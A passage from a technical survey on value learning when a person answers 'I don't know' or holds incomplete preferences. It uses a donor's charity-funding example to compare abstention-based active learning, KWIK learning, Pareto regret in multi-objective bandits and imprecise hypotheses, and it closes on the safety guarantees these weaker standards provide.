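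For example, the donor may have one lower and one upper limit on the size of a weekly gift. She is sure that $400 to $600 is fine, and that $200 or less and $900 or more are not. She doesn't know about amounts between $200 and $400 or between $600 and $900. She can't consistently answer ? for $500, because every range that includes $400 and $600 includes $500. She can't answer ? for $100 either, because a range that included both $100 and $400 would include $200, which she rejects.

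Her labels change at four places. If gifts are whole dollars from 0 to 1,000 and the learner is given that $500 is fine, repeated halving finds each change in at most nine questions, so all four take at most 36. A donor without gaps would have only two limits, and 18 questions would be enough. After 36 questions the learner meets all of Frazier and colleagues' requirements, but it still can't determine whether to send $700.

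A consistently ignorant donor answers + if every reward function in the feasible set gives yes, − if every one gives no, and ? if they differ. She says yes when asked whether the food bank (A) is worth more than an evening of deciding for herself (C), but says she doesn't know whether the health programme (B) is worth more than the food bank.

Gaps make learning harder for some concept classes than for others. A *DNF formula* accepts an item that meets every condition on at least one of several lists, such as "local and audited" or "medical and cheap". It is *monotone* if no condition is negative, so extra qualities never count against a charity. Frazier and colleagues show that monotone DNF formulas can still be learned when there are gaps. If the donor definitely approves a charity, she must also approve one with the same qualities and more. If she doesn't definitely reject a charity, she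 can't definitely reject one with more qualities either. Both edges of the gap are therefore monotone formulas, and the learner can treat each as an ordinary learning problem.

Learning is also still possible for boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit on each of several quantities, though the gaps can have odd shapes. Suppose the donor approves projects that cost $40,000 to $60,000 and last 12 to 24 months, and rejects one that costs $80,000 and lasts 36 months. She must then reject a project that costs $90,000 and lasts 48 months, because any box containing it and the approved projects would also contain the rejected one. But her answers don't determine whether she would approve a project that costs $90,000 and lasts 18 months.

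The negative result concerns *Horn clauses*, which are rules with any number of conditions and at most one requirement, such as "if a charity is large and works overseas, it must be audited". A learner can find a set of such rules efficiently when the teacher always knows the answer. If the teacher sometimes doesn't know, the problem becomes as hard as learning DNF formulas in which conditions may be negative, for which nobody has found an efficient general method.

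The reason is that one list from a DNF formula, such as "overseas and not religious", can be written as Horn clauses. Suppose the donor is unsure which of several lists is the right rule. She definitely rejects a charity only if it fails every list, so the rest are the charities that meet at least one. That condition is a DNF formula, and a learner that could always find the edge of her gap could learn any such formula. Missing answers can therefore make learning slow even when the available answers determine the result.

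### What silence reveals

To Frazier and colleagues' learner, a ? is a fact about the teacher. Whether it is also evidence about the hidden answer depends on why she is silent. (If she has no settled preference, there is no hidden answer to find.)

*Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) assumes that whether a labeller stays silent is unrelated to the answer she would have given. The learner starts with two independent sets of probabilities, one for how items should be labelled and one for how likely the labeller is to stay silent on each. A label updates both sets, but silence updates only the second. Asking again doesn't help, because a labeller who declines an item once always declines it. The learner can ask only a fixed number of questions, so it benefits from finding out which ones she tends to answer.

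Nguyen and colleagues' learner gives each question a score. For a question with two equally likely answers and an estimated chance $r$ that the teacher stays silent, the score is $1 - r^2 - (1-r)^2/2$. This is 0.5 if she is certain to answer and 0.67 if she has a one-in-three chance of staying silent, so the learner ranks the question she may decline higher. Its objective counts learning about her habits as well as about the labels. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the learner achieves at least 63% of the best possible average on that objective, but this does not guarantee 63% of what could be learned about the labels.

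Silence is more useful if it becomes likelier near the line between two answers. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study a labeller who may stay silent or give a wrong label. In their simplest case, the learner has to locate a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1, such as the donor's upper limit on a scale from nothing to $1,000. It can ask about the same point $x$ repeatedly. Three conditions describe the labeller, where $z$ is the distance between $x$ and $\theta$, and $f$ is a function that never decreases as $z$ grows:

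| Condition | Chance of silence | Chance that a label is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Never lower at a point closer to $\theta$ | At most 1/2 |
| 2 | At most $1 - f(z)$ | At most $\tfrac12(1 - Cz^\beta)$ |
| 3 | Exactly $1 - f(z)$, where $f$ falls by at least a fixed proportion whenever $z$ shrinks by a third | No further limit |

Their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain $\theta$ and asks repeatedly about the points a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along. It discards the left quarter if the first point gets clearly more replies than the middle one, since $\theta$ must then be closer to the middle point than to the first. It also does so if the labels at the first point show that $\theta$ lies further right. It treats the right quarter the same way.

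Under Condition 1 alone, whenever the algorithm stops, its estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$ with high probability. Adding Condition 2 limits the number of questions to about $\varepsilon^{-2\beta}/f(\varepsilon/2)$. With Condition 3 instead, the limit is about $1/f(\varepsilon/2)$. If $f(z) = z$, $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first limit is two million questions and the second is 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in either case. Under Condition 3, the learner could ignore the labels and find the threshold from the silences alone.

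Condition 3 excludes a labeller whose rate of silence is constant around the threshold. If the donor stays silent 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the learner gains no information from comparing reply rates within that range and has to rely on noisy labels. Both figures above also grow quickly when items have several features and the threshold becomes a surface. With three features and the least smooth surfaces the theory allows, they are at least 10,000 times larger.

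Abstentions slow a learner down less than random labels do. Suppose one labeller gives a random label with probability $1 - z$, and another abstains with the same probability but is never wrong when it answers. Finding $\theta$ to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 questions with the first labeller and 100 with the second. Yan and colleagues explain that a noisy label can mislead the learner but an abstention never does.

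That is true only while Condition 1 holds. Suppose the donor's limit is $200, but she avoids talking about sums near $500 because a late relative used to give that much. The algorithm first asks about $250, $500 and $750. It gets more replies at $250 than at $500, so it can conclude that the limit is closer to $500 and permanently discard everything below $250, including the true limit.

The same replies can also support different conclusions. If we assume only that the donor is consistently ignorant, her silence between $600 and $900 doesn't indicate where her upper limit is. If her silence depends only on the distance from the limit, as Condition 1 implies, the limit must be halfway between, at $750. Regan and Boutilier rely on a similar assumption when they treat "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value is close to the number in the question.

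### How much silence is worth

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, calculate the value of a question when the chance of a reply depends partly on the rule the learner is trying to find and partly on the person's habits. The information from one question is

$$K = rJ + r(1-r)\,qq^\top,$$

where $r$ is the chance of a reply, $J$ is the information in a label, and $q$ measures how strongly the log-odds of a reply depend on each unknown parameter. The first term comes from the label, if there is one, and the second from seeing whether she replies. If $r$ is zero, so is $K$. A question that she is certain to ignore provides no information, however much her silence on other questions reveals.

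Even if silence depends on the answer, the learner may not be able to interpret it. Suppose the donor never reveals $u$, but changes the subject in 90% of conversations about the villages if the benefits fade and in 60% if they last. A program that knows these figures can learn $u$ by counting, so the question is answerable. But if the program doesn't know whether she avoids bad news or good news, a rate of 90% is consistent with both values of $u$. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan prove a similar condition for their model, in which silence adds information about the rule only if the learner can separate the rule's effect on the reply rate from that of the person's habits.

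In their main example, people reply less often to items that are hard to classify. Silence about an item exactly on the boundary gives the learner no direct information about the rule, because difficulty peaks there and shifting the boundary slightly barely changes the chance of a reply. The useful items are some distance from the boundary. With the boundary at 0.3 and a strong link between difficulty and silence, the best question is at about 1.22, compared with 0.57 for a learner that expects a label every time.

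The measured gains are small. In simulations with an average reply rate of 40%, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan compared their criterion with a version that used silence to fit the model but ignored the information silence would provide when choosing questions. Over 500 runs, the full criterion had the lower average error in all six settings where silence was informative. The only statistically clear difference was in the setting with a moderate link between difficulty and silence and 900 questions, where the full criterion's error above the unavoidable minimum was 23% lower, or about 0.01 percentage points.

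They also used real silences. Ten people had sorted 2,999 consumer complaints into categories and could decline any of them. They replied to 97% of the easiest tenth and 83% of the hardest. The experiment kept each person's pattern of replies but substituted the correct category whenever someone answered, so it doesn't test how the method copes with human mistakes. Every method started with the same 300 questions:

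| How the learner picks further questions | Error after 150 more | Error after 600 more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Most uncertain items first | 24.6% | 23.5% |
| Value of the label, discounted for silence | 25.8% | 23.2% |
| Full criterion | 25.8% | 23.1% |

After 600 further questions, the full criterion's advantage over the discounted version is about 0.12 percentage points. This advantage is statistically clear on average across the ten people, but for only one of them individually. The two methods also differ in how they calculate information from past replies, so the value placed on silence may not have caused the improvement.

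### Letting the learner decline

We can let the learner abstain too. In the version that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a fixed loss $c$. A learner that knows the probabilities should abstain whenever its best guess is wrong with probability greater than $c$.

Handing a decision back to the donor is an abstention that carries a penalty. While the food bank is open, the program should never hand one back, because A is worth more than C in both columns. If the food bank closes, the program should do so when the probability that the benefits last is below 1/6. Chow's rule therefore depends on a prior for $u$, just as expected value does.

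*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) uses Chow's rule to reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose declining to answer incurs a loss of 0.4. The learner should decline when the chance that the right answer is yes lies between 40% and 60%. If it couldn't decline, it might have to distinguish a chance of 50.1% from one of 49.9%, which takes on the order of a million labels. With the option to decline, it can stop once it knows the chance is between 40% and 60%, after on the order of 100 labels, ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the class. Learners that ask about whatever they are unsure of also tend to waste questions on near coin tosses, which this method avoids.

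The saving depends on comparing the learner with the best classifier that never declines. Zhu and Nowak point out that the saving disappears if the comparator may decline too, because the learner then has to determine whether a chance lies just inside or just outside the band.

### Knowing what one knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a stricter standard. In each round, an adversary picks an input, and the learner must either give the correct output to within $\varepsilon$ or reply "unknown". The run fails if any answer falls outside that margin, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The number of "unknown" replies must stay within a fixed bound however long the run lasts.

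When there are finitely many candidate rules and no noise, a simple method meets this standard. The learner keeps every candidate that fits what it has seen. If they all agree about an input, it gives their answer. Otherwise it replies "unknown", sees the true output, and drops at least one candidate. Starting with $N$ candidates, it can reply "unknown" at most $N - 1$ times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner can predict every evening correctly after at most 89 "unknown" replies. Memorising the outcome for every possible group of patrons could take 1,024 such replies.

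For values that are linear in $d$ features, the learner needs to reply "unknown" at most $d$ times if the outputs have no noise. It can compute an input's value when the input lies in the span of inputs whose values it has already seen, much as in linear partial monitoring. Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of recognising unknowns with a traveller choosing among three routes. A learner that guesses plausible costs for roads it hasn't tried keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never discovers one that costs 12, whereas a learner that recognises a road's cost as unknown tries it.

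The donor's program needs more "unknown" replies when her answers are noisy. It needs at most 185, each followed by one of her answers, to value the food bank to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For $d$ features, the bound that Li and colleagues cite grows like $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithms.

A learner that must never be wrong can need far more labels than one that may occasionally be wrong. Suppose a charity qualifies only if it has every required feature, and the learner has to find out which of $n$ features are required. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and will make at most $n + 1$ mistakes. A learner that is not allowed mistakes can need to reply "unknown" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. For 40 features, that is about a million "unknown" replies, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

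Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study the cases in between. For any finite class, they give a method that minimises the number of "unknown" replies for a given number of permitted mistakes, though it can take a lot of computation. A cruder method shows how much permitting one mistake can reduce the number of "unknown" replies. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate rules with yes-or-no answers, and the learner finds out whenever it is wrong. If 100 or fewer candidates disagree with the majority, the learner gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, at most 100 candidates remain, and the learner can finish with at most 99 "unknown" replies and no further mistakes. If more than 100 disagree, it replies "unknown" and drops at least 101 candidates, which can happen at most 99 times.

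| Mistakes permitted | Most "unknown" replies |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 198 |
| 13 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always follows the majority, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates.

Sayedi and colleagues also found faster methods for some classes, including rules that accept anything with at least one of several features. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2014), in *Learning Disjunctions*, later nearly achieved the best possible trade-off for that kind of rule. All these bounds assume that one candidate is always right. According to *SafePredict*, which describes a method for refusing doubtful predictions, later work lets the best candidate make a limited number of errors.

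### When no label follows

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the learner observes the true output after every "unknown" reply. The bound of $N - 1$ depends on this, because the learner cannot rule out a candidate without the observation. In the donor's problem, only two candidates remain once the program has the constants, so the bound allows one "unknown" reply to the question of whether B is worth more than A. But no observation follows that reply, so both candidates remain and the program is in the same position the next week.

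Li and colleagues don't treat this case, but the two-worlds argument shows that a cleverer method would not help. Suppose an adversary asks the same question every round, two candidates disagree about the answer, and the learner sees nothing that distinguishes them. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner ever gives an answer, which is the same whichever candidate is true. For at least one candidate, the first answer is wrong with probability at least $q/2$. The probability of failure can be at most $\delta$, so $q$ can be at most $2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the learner replies "unknown" in every round with probability at least 90%, so the number of "unknown" replies grows with the length of the run.

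If labels come only sometimes, a weaker bound still holds. Suppose each "unknown" reply brings a true label with probability at least $\rho$, whatever happened before. By the same counting argument, the expected number of "unknown" replies is at most $(N-1)/\rho$. The same factor $1/\rho$ appears in monitored MDPs, and it grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero.

Zhu and Nowak's learner would go wrong in another way, because it declines only when it has evidence that the answer is close to a coin toss, as when the donor is torn. If she never replies about some charity, the range of probabilities that the learner considers possible for her answer may stay wide. Under their rule, the learner then keeps asking and eventually gives whichever answer its best-fitting model makes more likely.

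Frazier and colleagues' third label can keep the number of "unknown" replies finite. If the donor reliably says "I don't know" whenever she doesn't, her "?" can serve as the label the program receives after replying "unknown". For gifts of 0 to 1,000 dollars, a program that memorises her labels replies "unknown" at most 1,001 times. After that, it can correctly predict that she won't know about $700. The program then distinguishes between what it hasn't yet learned and what she can't tell it, but it is no closer to finding her limit.

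Avoiding wrong answers doesn't keep regret low either. If the program must name the best action each week or hand the decision back, it hands back every decision, because it can't rule out either value of $u$. This is worse in both columns than always funding the food bank. Unless the program can ask a mentor to act in its place, it does better to fund the food bank and leave the question about $u$ open.

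## Targets that are sets because the person has no settled preference

A donor who says "I don't know" about the health programme is missing a fact, but she could also know all the facts and still be undecided. Suppose option B instead funds an animal sanctuary, and she can't settle how much weight to give animal suffering relative to human hunger. The sanctuary is worth 1.0 under one valuation, $u = +1$, and 0.4 under the other, $u = -1$. She considers both legitimate, so there is no hidden true reward function from which to calculate ordinary regret. The program can still avoid any choice that is worse than another under both valuations.

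### Incomplete preferences and the small-improvement test

Decision theory usually assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that given any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Preferences are *incomplete* if neither is true for some pair. Indifference and incompleteness are hard to tell apart because in both cases the person doesn't favour either option. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage discussed this difficulty in 1954.

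The *small-improvement test* is meant to distinguish indifference from having no settled preference. Suppose the donor prefers neither the food bank nor the sanctuary. The food bank then finds a sponsor, which raises its worth from 0.6 to 0.61 under both valuations. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the food bank. But 0.61 is still between the sanctuary's two values, 0.4 and 1.0, so she remains undecided. She would prefer the food bank under both valuations only if the sponsor added more than 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

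Philosophers dispute what the test proves. *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (Raleigh, 2023) points out that the test assumes preferences are transitive. Someone who assumes completeness instead can take the same judgements as evidence that transitivity fails. On that reading, the donor is indifferent between the food bank and the sanctuary, and between the sanctuary and the improved food bank, yet prefers the improved food bank to the original. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't distinguish incomparable options from cases where "better than" is vague, and Gustafsson (2013) argues that some of the comparisons might be indeterminate. On all these views, a value learner would be wrong to record the sanctuary as worth exactly 0.6.

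The test does not show why she is undecided. A donor who doesn't know whether a health programme's benefits last and can't put a probability on it would respond to the sponsor in the same way.

Most learners cannot run the test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the preference data used to align AI systems generally force people to choose between two alternatives, without the option of calling them incomparable. As a result, a fully rational person can appear to make mistakes.

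Repeating a forced-choice question is a poor substitute for the simpler option of letting a donor say that she can't compare two charities. In the Bradley–Terry model, an indifferent donor would choose the improved food bank 50.25% of the time, and it would take about 160,000 answers to distinguish that from 50%. An improvement of 0.3 would raise her rate to 57%, which takes about 180 answers to detect. But the model doesn't describe how a donor with incomplete preferences chooses when forced to, so she might also pick the food bank 57% of the time.

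### Representing preferences by a set of utility functions

With complete preferences, the standard theory represents a person by one utility function, which here does the same job as a reward function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that a set of functions can represent incomplete preferences. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write $p \succeq q$ if the person considers lottery $p$ at least as good as lottery $q$. The relation must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself. It must also satisfy two axioms:

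- *Independence*: if $p \succeq q$, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, preserves the ranking.
- *Continuity*: if $p_n \succeq q_n$ all along two converging sequences of lotteries, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

If the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does, these axioms hold exactly when there is a closed and convex set $\mathcal{U}$ of continuous utility functions such that

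$$p \succeq q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[v] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[v] \;\text{ for every } v \in \mathcal{U}.$$

For the donor, $\mathcal{U}$ contains the two columns and all their weighted averages. She prefers the food bank to handing the decision back (C), because 0.6 is above 0.5 in every one of these functions. She has no preference between the food bank and the sanctuary, because the functions disagree about which is better.

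Her preferences determine the set only up to multiplying any function in it by a positive number or adding a constant to it. Suppose we multiply the column $u = +1$ by 10, so that the food bank is worth 6 and the sanctuary 10. Her preferences are unchanged, but the minimax-regret policy now funds the sanctuary 95% of the time instead of 67%. Minimax regret therefore needs a common unit that incomplete preferences alone do not provide.

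Independence is the most contested condition. Suppose option D is now a poultry farm that would feed many people but make its animals suffer, so that it is still worth 0 if $u = +1$ and 1.0 if $u = -1$. A lottery that funds B with probability 5/8 and D with probability 3/8 is still worth 0.625 either way. By the theorem, she must prefer this lottery to the food bank, which is worth 0.6, even though she will not prefer whichever project it funds, the sanctuary or the poultry farm, to the food bank she gave up.

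This violates *Negative Dominance*, the principle that a person can prefer one lottery to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with Independence whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and suggests giving up Independence. A defender of Independence can reply that the lottery is better by both valuations, as someone who made the choice many times would find.

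### What counts as success

A program that serves a set of utility functions succeeds if it chooses an *undominated* option, one that no available alternative beats under every function in the set. Among A, B and C, the food bank and the sanctuary are undominated. C is dominated because it is worth 0.1 less than the food bank under both valuations. The donor's answers reveal both columns, so the program needs nothing else to meet this target. With a single unknown reward function, any program would lose an average of at least 2/15 per round in one column of the same table.

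An option can be undominated without being best under any function. Suppose a vegetarian soup kitchen is worth 0.7 if $u = +1$ and 0.5 if $u = -1$. It beats the food bank under one valuation and the sanctuary under the other, so it is undominated. But it isn't best under either valuation or under any weighted average of them. With a weight of one third on $u = +1$, for example, it is worth 0.567, while the food bank and the sanctuary are both worth 0.6.

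The gap closes if the program can use lotteries. Funding the sanctuary with probability 0.4 and the food bank otherwise has an expected worth of 0.76 under one valuation and 0.52 under the other, which beats the soup kitchen under both. When the program can choose any lottery over finitely many options, an option is undominated exactly when it is best under some weighted average of the valuations. If the program faces the same choice every week and the worths add up across weeks, it can get nearly the same effect by alternating between options.

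The simplest way to find an undominated option is therefore to maximise one weighted average. With equal weights, as with an even prior, the program funds the sanctuary. The choice is defensible, but a program that kept only the average would falsely report that she prefers the sanctuary. Dubra and colleagues point out that, in general, one cannot recover incomplete preferences from a single function of this kind. Maximising it finds one undominated option, whereas the whole set $\mathcal{U}$ identifies all of them.

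### Pareto regret

*Pareto regret* turns this target into a running score. It comes from research on bandits with several objectives, in which each pull of a lever returns a list of rewards. Here the objectives are the two valuations. Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, study the case where each option's rewards vary randomly around fixed averages. Let $\mu_a^{(j)}$ be the average reward of option $a$ on objective $j$. The option's *Pareto gap* is the smallest amount that one would have to add on every objective to stop it being dominated:

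$$\Delta_a = \max_b \min_j \big[\mu_b^{(j)} - \mu_a^{(j)}\big].$$

Pareto regret is the sum of the gaps of the options the learner picks. The food bank and the sanctuary have gaps of zero, and C has a gap of 0.1, so a learner that hands back the decision for 1,000 weeks has a Pareto regret of 100.

Guan and Xu's algorithm compares the two leading options on each objective and keeps sampling where it is least certain. As soon as one objective has a clear winner, it picks that option for the rest of the run. With $K$ options, its Pareto regret is at most of order

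$$\frac{K\log T}{g},$$

where $g$ is the largest lead that any option has over the runner-up on any single objective. The number of objectives doesn't appear in this leading term, and no algorithm can improve on the order in general. In the donor's case, the sanctuary leads by 0.4 if $u = +1$, and the food bank leads by 0.1 if $u = -1$, so $g = 0.4$. Over 10,000 rounds, confirming a lead of 0.4 takes roughly 460 samples of each leading option, and confirming a lead of 0.1 takes about 7,400. The algorithm will therefore almost certainly settle on the sanctuary before it has worked out which option is best under the other valuation.

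Such a learner does optimise one objective and ignore the rest, as a critic might object, but the theory depends on this. The margin by which an alternative beats the learner on every objective is at most its margin on any one of them, so a learner with low regret on one objective also has low Pareto regret. Guan and Xu (2026), in *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits*, show that this approach achieves the best possible rate even when an adversary chooses the rewards. If some option has a perfect record on some objective, and there are at least four options and two objectives, worst-case Pareto regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ options and $T$ rounds. A learner can achieve this by running a suitable single-objective algorithm on any objective fixed in advance.

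A program can have zero Pareto regret and still choose badly. If a fishing cooperative (F), worth 0.61 if $u = -1$ and nothing if $u = +1$, replaces the poultry farm, a program that always funds it has zero Pareto regret. Yet compared with funding the food bank, the program gains only 0.01 if $u = -1$ and loses 0.6 if $u = +1$. Ties make the problem worse. If two options are worth $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, both have a gap of zero, though nobody has a reason to choose the second. Guan and Xu note that adding an objective on which all options are always equal reduces every policy's Pareto regret to zero. If the donor's designer includes a third valuation under which all charities are equal, the program can therefore hand back every decision and still have zero Pareto regret.

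One defence of the standard is that a loss of 0.6 outweighs a gain of 0.01 only if the two are measured in a common unit, which the donor may not have. If she does prefer the food bank to the cooperative, the designer has made $\mathcal{U}$ too large. Her preference rules out every $u$ below about $-0.97$, and the cooperative is then dominated. Pareto regret is a weaker test when the set of valuations is too large, so the program should ask about such lopsided trades before it relies on the score.

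On data from Spotify, Guan and Xu's algorithm had less than a hundredth of the Pareto regret of the methods they compared it with, and it always chose an option that no other could beat on one objective without doing worse on another. On a measure of fairness between objectives, it did worse than those methods in some groups of data and better in others. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), which also treats fairness, proves a logarithmic Pareto regret bound for several learners that share estimates.

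Adding up gaps round by round also misses a loss that builds up over time. Suppose the program alternates between funding the sanctuary and the fishing cooperative. Each option has a gap of zero, so the program's Pareto regret in the random setting is zero. But its average weekly reward is 0.5 if $u = +1$ and 0.505 if $u = -1$, while always funding the food bank would have earned 0.6 a week in either case. The definition for adversarial rewards compares total rewards instead, which gives this program a regret of 95 after 1,000 weeks.

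### Switching between incomparable options

A program can also lose by changing its mind about a single gift. Suppose it holds the donor's gift for the year and can move it for a charge that lowers its worth by 0.01 each time. It accepts any move that doesn't make things worse under both valuations. It starts with C, and three offers arrive in turn:

| Step | New position | Worth if $u = +1$ | Worth if $u = -1$ | Compared with staying |
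| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | C | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| 1 | A | 0.59 | 0.59 | Better under both |
| 2 | B | 0.98 | 0.38 | Better by 0.39 or worse by 0.21 |
| 3 | C | 0.47 | 0.47 | Worse by 0.51 or better by 0.09 |

Each move is permissible by itself, but the donor ends up back at C and 0.03 worse off under both valuations. She loses another 0.03 each time the same three offers are repeated.

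One remedy is to keep the current option unless the new one is better under every valuation. The program then moves from C to the food bank and stays there. Every move is an improvement under both valuations, so the program can never end up with something worse than it started with. But it may miss good opportunities. Suppose a project worth 0.8 under both valuations accepts gifts only from current supporters of the sanctuary. The program would have to support the sanctuary first, but the rule keeps it at the food bank.

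If the offers are known in advance, a program can avoid that problem by comparing whole sequences of moves and ruling out any plan whose final result is dominated by another's. But the offers often aren't known, and the program must also be able to keep to its plan. Once the gift is with the sanctuary, the donor's preferences between the sanctuary and C give the program no reason to refuse step 3.

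A program that can't predict later offers can use its memory, refusing anything that is worse under both valuations than an option it could have kept earlier. It accepts the sanctuary at step 2 but refuses C at step 3, because C's 0.47 is below the 0.59 it had at the food bank. Its choices now depend on its history, so a replacement program without the old records would take C. If the food bank has since closed, it is also unclear why it should still count against C.

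The last remedy is to pick a weighted average and maximise it. With equal weights, the program moves to the food bank, then to the sanctuary, and stays there. This prevents the cycle, and Dubra and colleagues prove that a suitable single function always exists under the conditions of their theorem. However, the designer has to choose the weights, and these determine whether the food bank or the sanctuary ranks higher, just as a prior would. Once the weights are set, even a tiny improvement can settle a close choice that the donor herself has not settled. If the aim is to respect her indecision, the memory rule seems better, provided the records survive.

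### Hypotheses that predict a set of outcomes

Sets can also describe what a learner expects to happen. Suppose the donor reviews each gift a week later, and her review of the sanctuary depends on which valuation she leans towards that day. Her leaning is unpredictable and has no stable frequency. An ordinary hypothesis would have to assign it a probability, but an *imprecise hypothesis* can set the average of the food bank's reviews at 0.6 and allow the sanctuary's average to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0.

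Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, develops this idea. A hypothesis $H$ assigns to each action $x$ a *credal set* $H(x)$, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. Each time it takes action $x$, an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for $x$, and may pick a different one every round. The learner sees the outcome and can compute its reward $r$. Over $N$ rounds its regret is

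$$N \max_x \min_{\zeta \in H(x)} \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[r] \;-\; \min_{\nu}\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right],$$

where $\nu$ ranges over everything the adversary could do under the true hypothesis. The first term is the reward that the best action guarantees. As in Rustichini regret, the benchmark is a worst case, but here the true hypothesis determines the range of possibilities, so the learner doesn't have to guard against every possibility that its signals leave open.

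Credal sets also fit some human judgements that no single probability can. Kosoy cites an experiment in which people value two bets on a ball drawn from an urn, one paying $100 if the ball is red and the other paying $100 if it is black. When people don't know how many balls of each colour the urn holds, they tend to value both bets below $50, as if each colour had a probability below one half. If the probability of red can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest expected value of each bet is $40.

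In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets traffic lights in a small city. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema, and other drivers cross both roads. The average total number of leisure trips and the average amount of crossing traffic are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can vary in any way, including with the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. The learner has to find the two averages, without predicting the split, and then set the lights to minimise waiting time under the worst possible split.

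Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps all the hypotheses that still fit the outcomes and adopts the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the outcomes can rule out a substantial part of the remaining set, then chooses again. The learner either receives about the reward that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least the true benchmark, or discards the hypothesis because it no longer fits. For the classes Kosoy considers, regret grows like $\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis class.

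The proof needs each hypothesis to impose linear equations on average outcomes, as the fixed total of trips does. Kosoy reports that regret bounds are often poor in simple examples where a hypothesis only sets a limit on the average reward. A designer who can say only that the sanctuary is worth "at least" some unknown amount may therefore get little help from this theorem. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies set-valued models with a more general measure of difficulty, which reflects how much regret a learner can incur while the hypotheses remain hard to distinguish.

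But an imprecise hypothesis doesn't preserve the donor's indecision. She has no preference between the food bank and the sanctuary, yet the benchmark ranks the food bank higher because the food bank guarantees more. This complete ranking protects the program from the cycle of three offers, but it again assumes a common unit.

A learner that outputs sets can leave such choices open. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a setting where the true rule assigns a set of acceptable labels to each situation, and the learner predicts a set before seeing one label. The prediction is correct if it contains that label and nothing outside the true set. For example, an app that suggests emojis should include the one the user picks and leave out any that wouldn't make sense. Kosoy proves that, with finitely many labels, the lowest achievable worst-case number of mistakes over $N$ rounds stays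 constant, grows like $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, or equals $N$, depending on the class of rules. If the class is finite, the number is constant and at most one less than the number of rules. The $\sqrt N$ rate can arise if the donor would accept either of two charities in every situation except one, where she would accept only the sanctuary, and infinitely many situations could be the exception. Even a learner that makes few mistakes may never discover everything she would accept, because she may never pick some acceptable options.

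## What the weaker guarantees say about safety

The donor will want to know what a low score by one of these weaker standards assures her of. Rustichini regret gives the simplest assurance. Let $v$ be the maximin value of the feasible set $F$, and let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ be the mixed actions that the program uses. Suppose its average Rustichini regret is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$v - \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{r \in F} r(\pi_t)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

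Her true reward function $r^*$ belongs to $F$, so $r^*(\pi_t)$ is never below the minimum in the sum. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*(\pi_t)\right] \ge v - \varepsilon.$$

The same argument works for every member of $F$, so nobody needs to know which one is true. In the donor's case, $v$ is 0.6, and her true average reward is at least $0.6 - \varepsilon$ whatever the value of $u$.

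This is only a floor. It doesn't make the program's choices optimal, since the health programme (B) would be worth 1.0 if $u = +1$. It doesn't make them acceptable either, because the donor might think that anything below 0.65 a week is a waste of her money. The other targets assure her of different amounts once the average regret, by whichever measure applies, has fallen to zero:

| Target | Worth assured if $u = +1$ | Worth assured if $u = -1$ |
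| --- | --- | --- |
| Rustichini regret | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Minimax regret | 0.867 | 0.467 |
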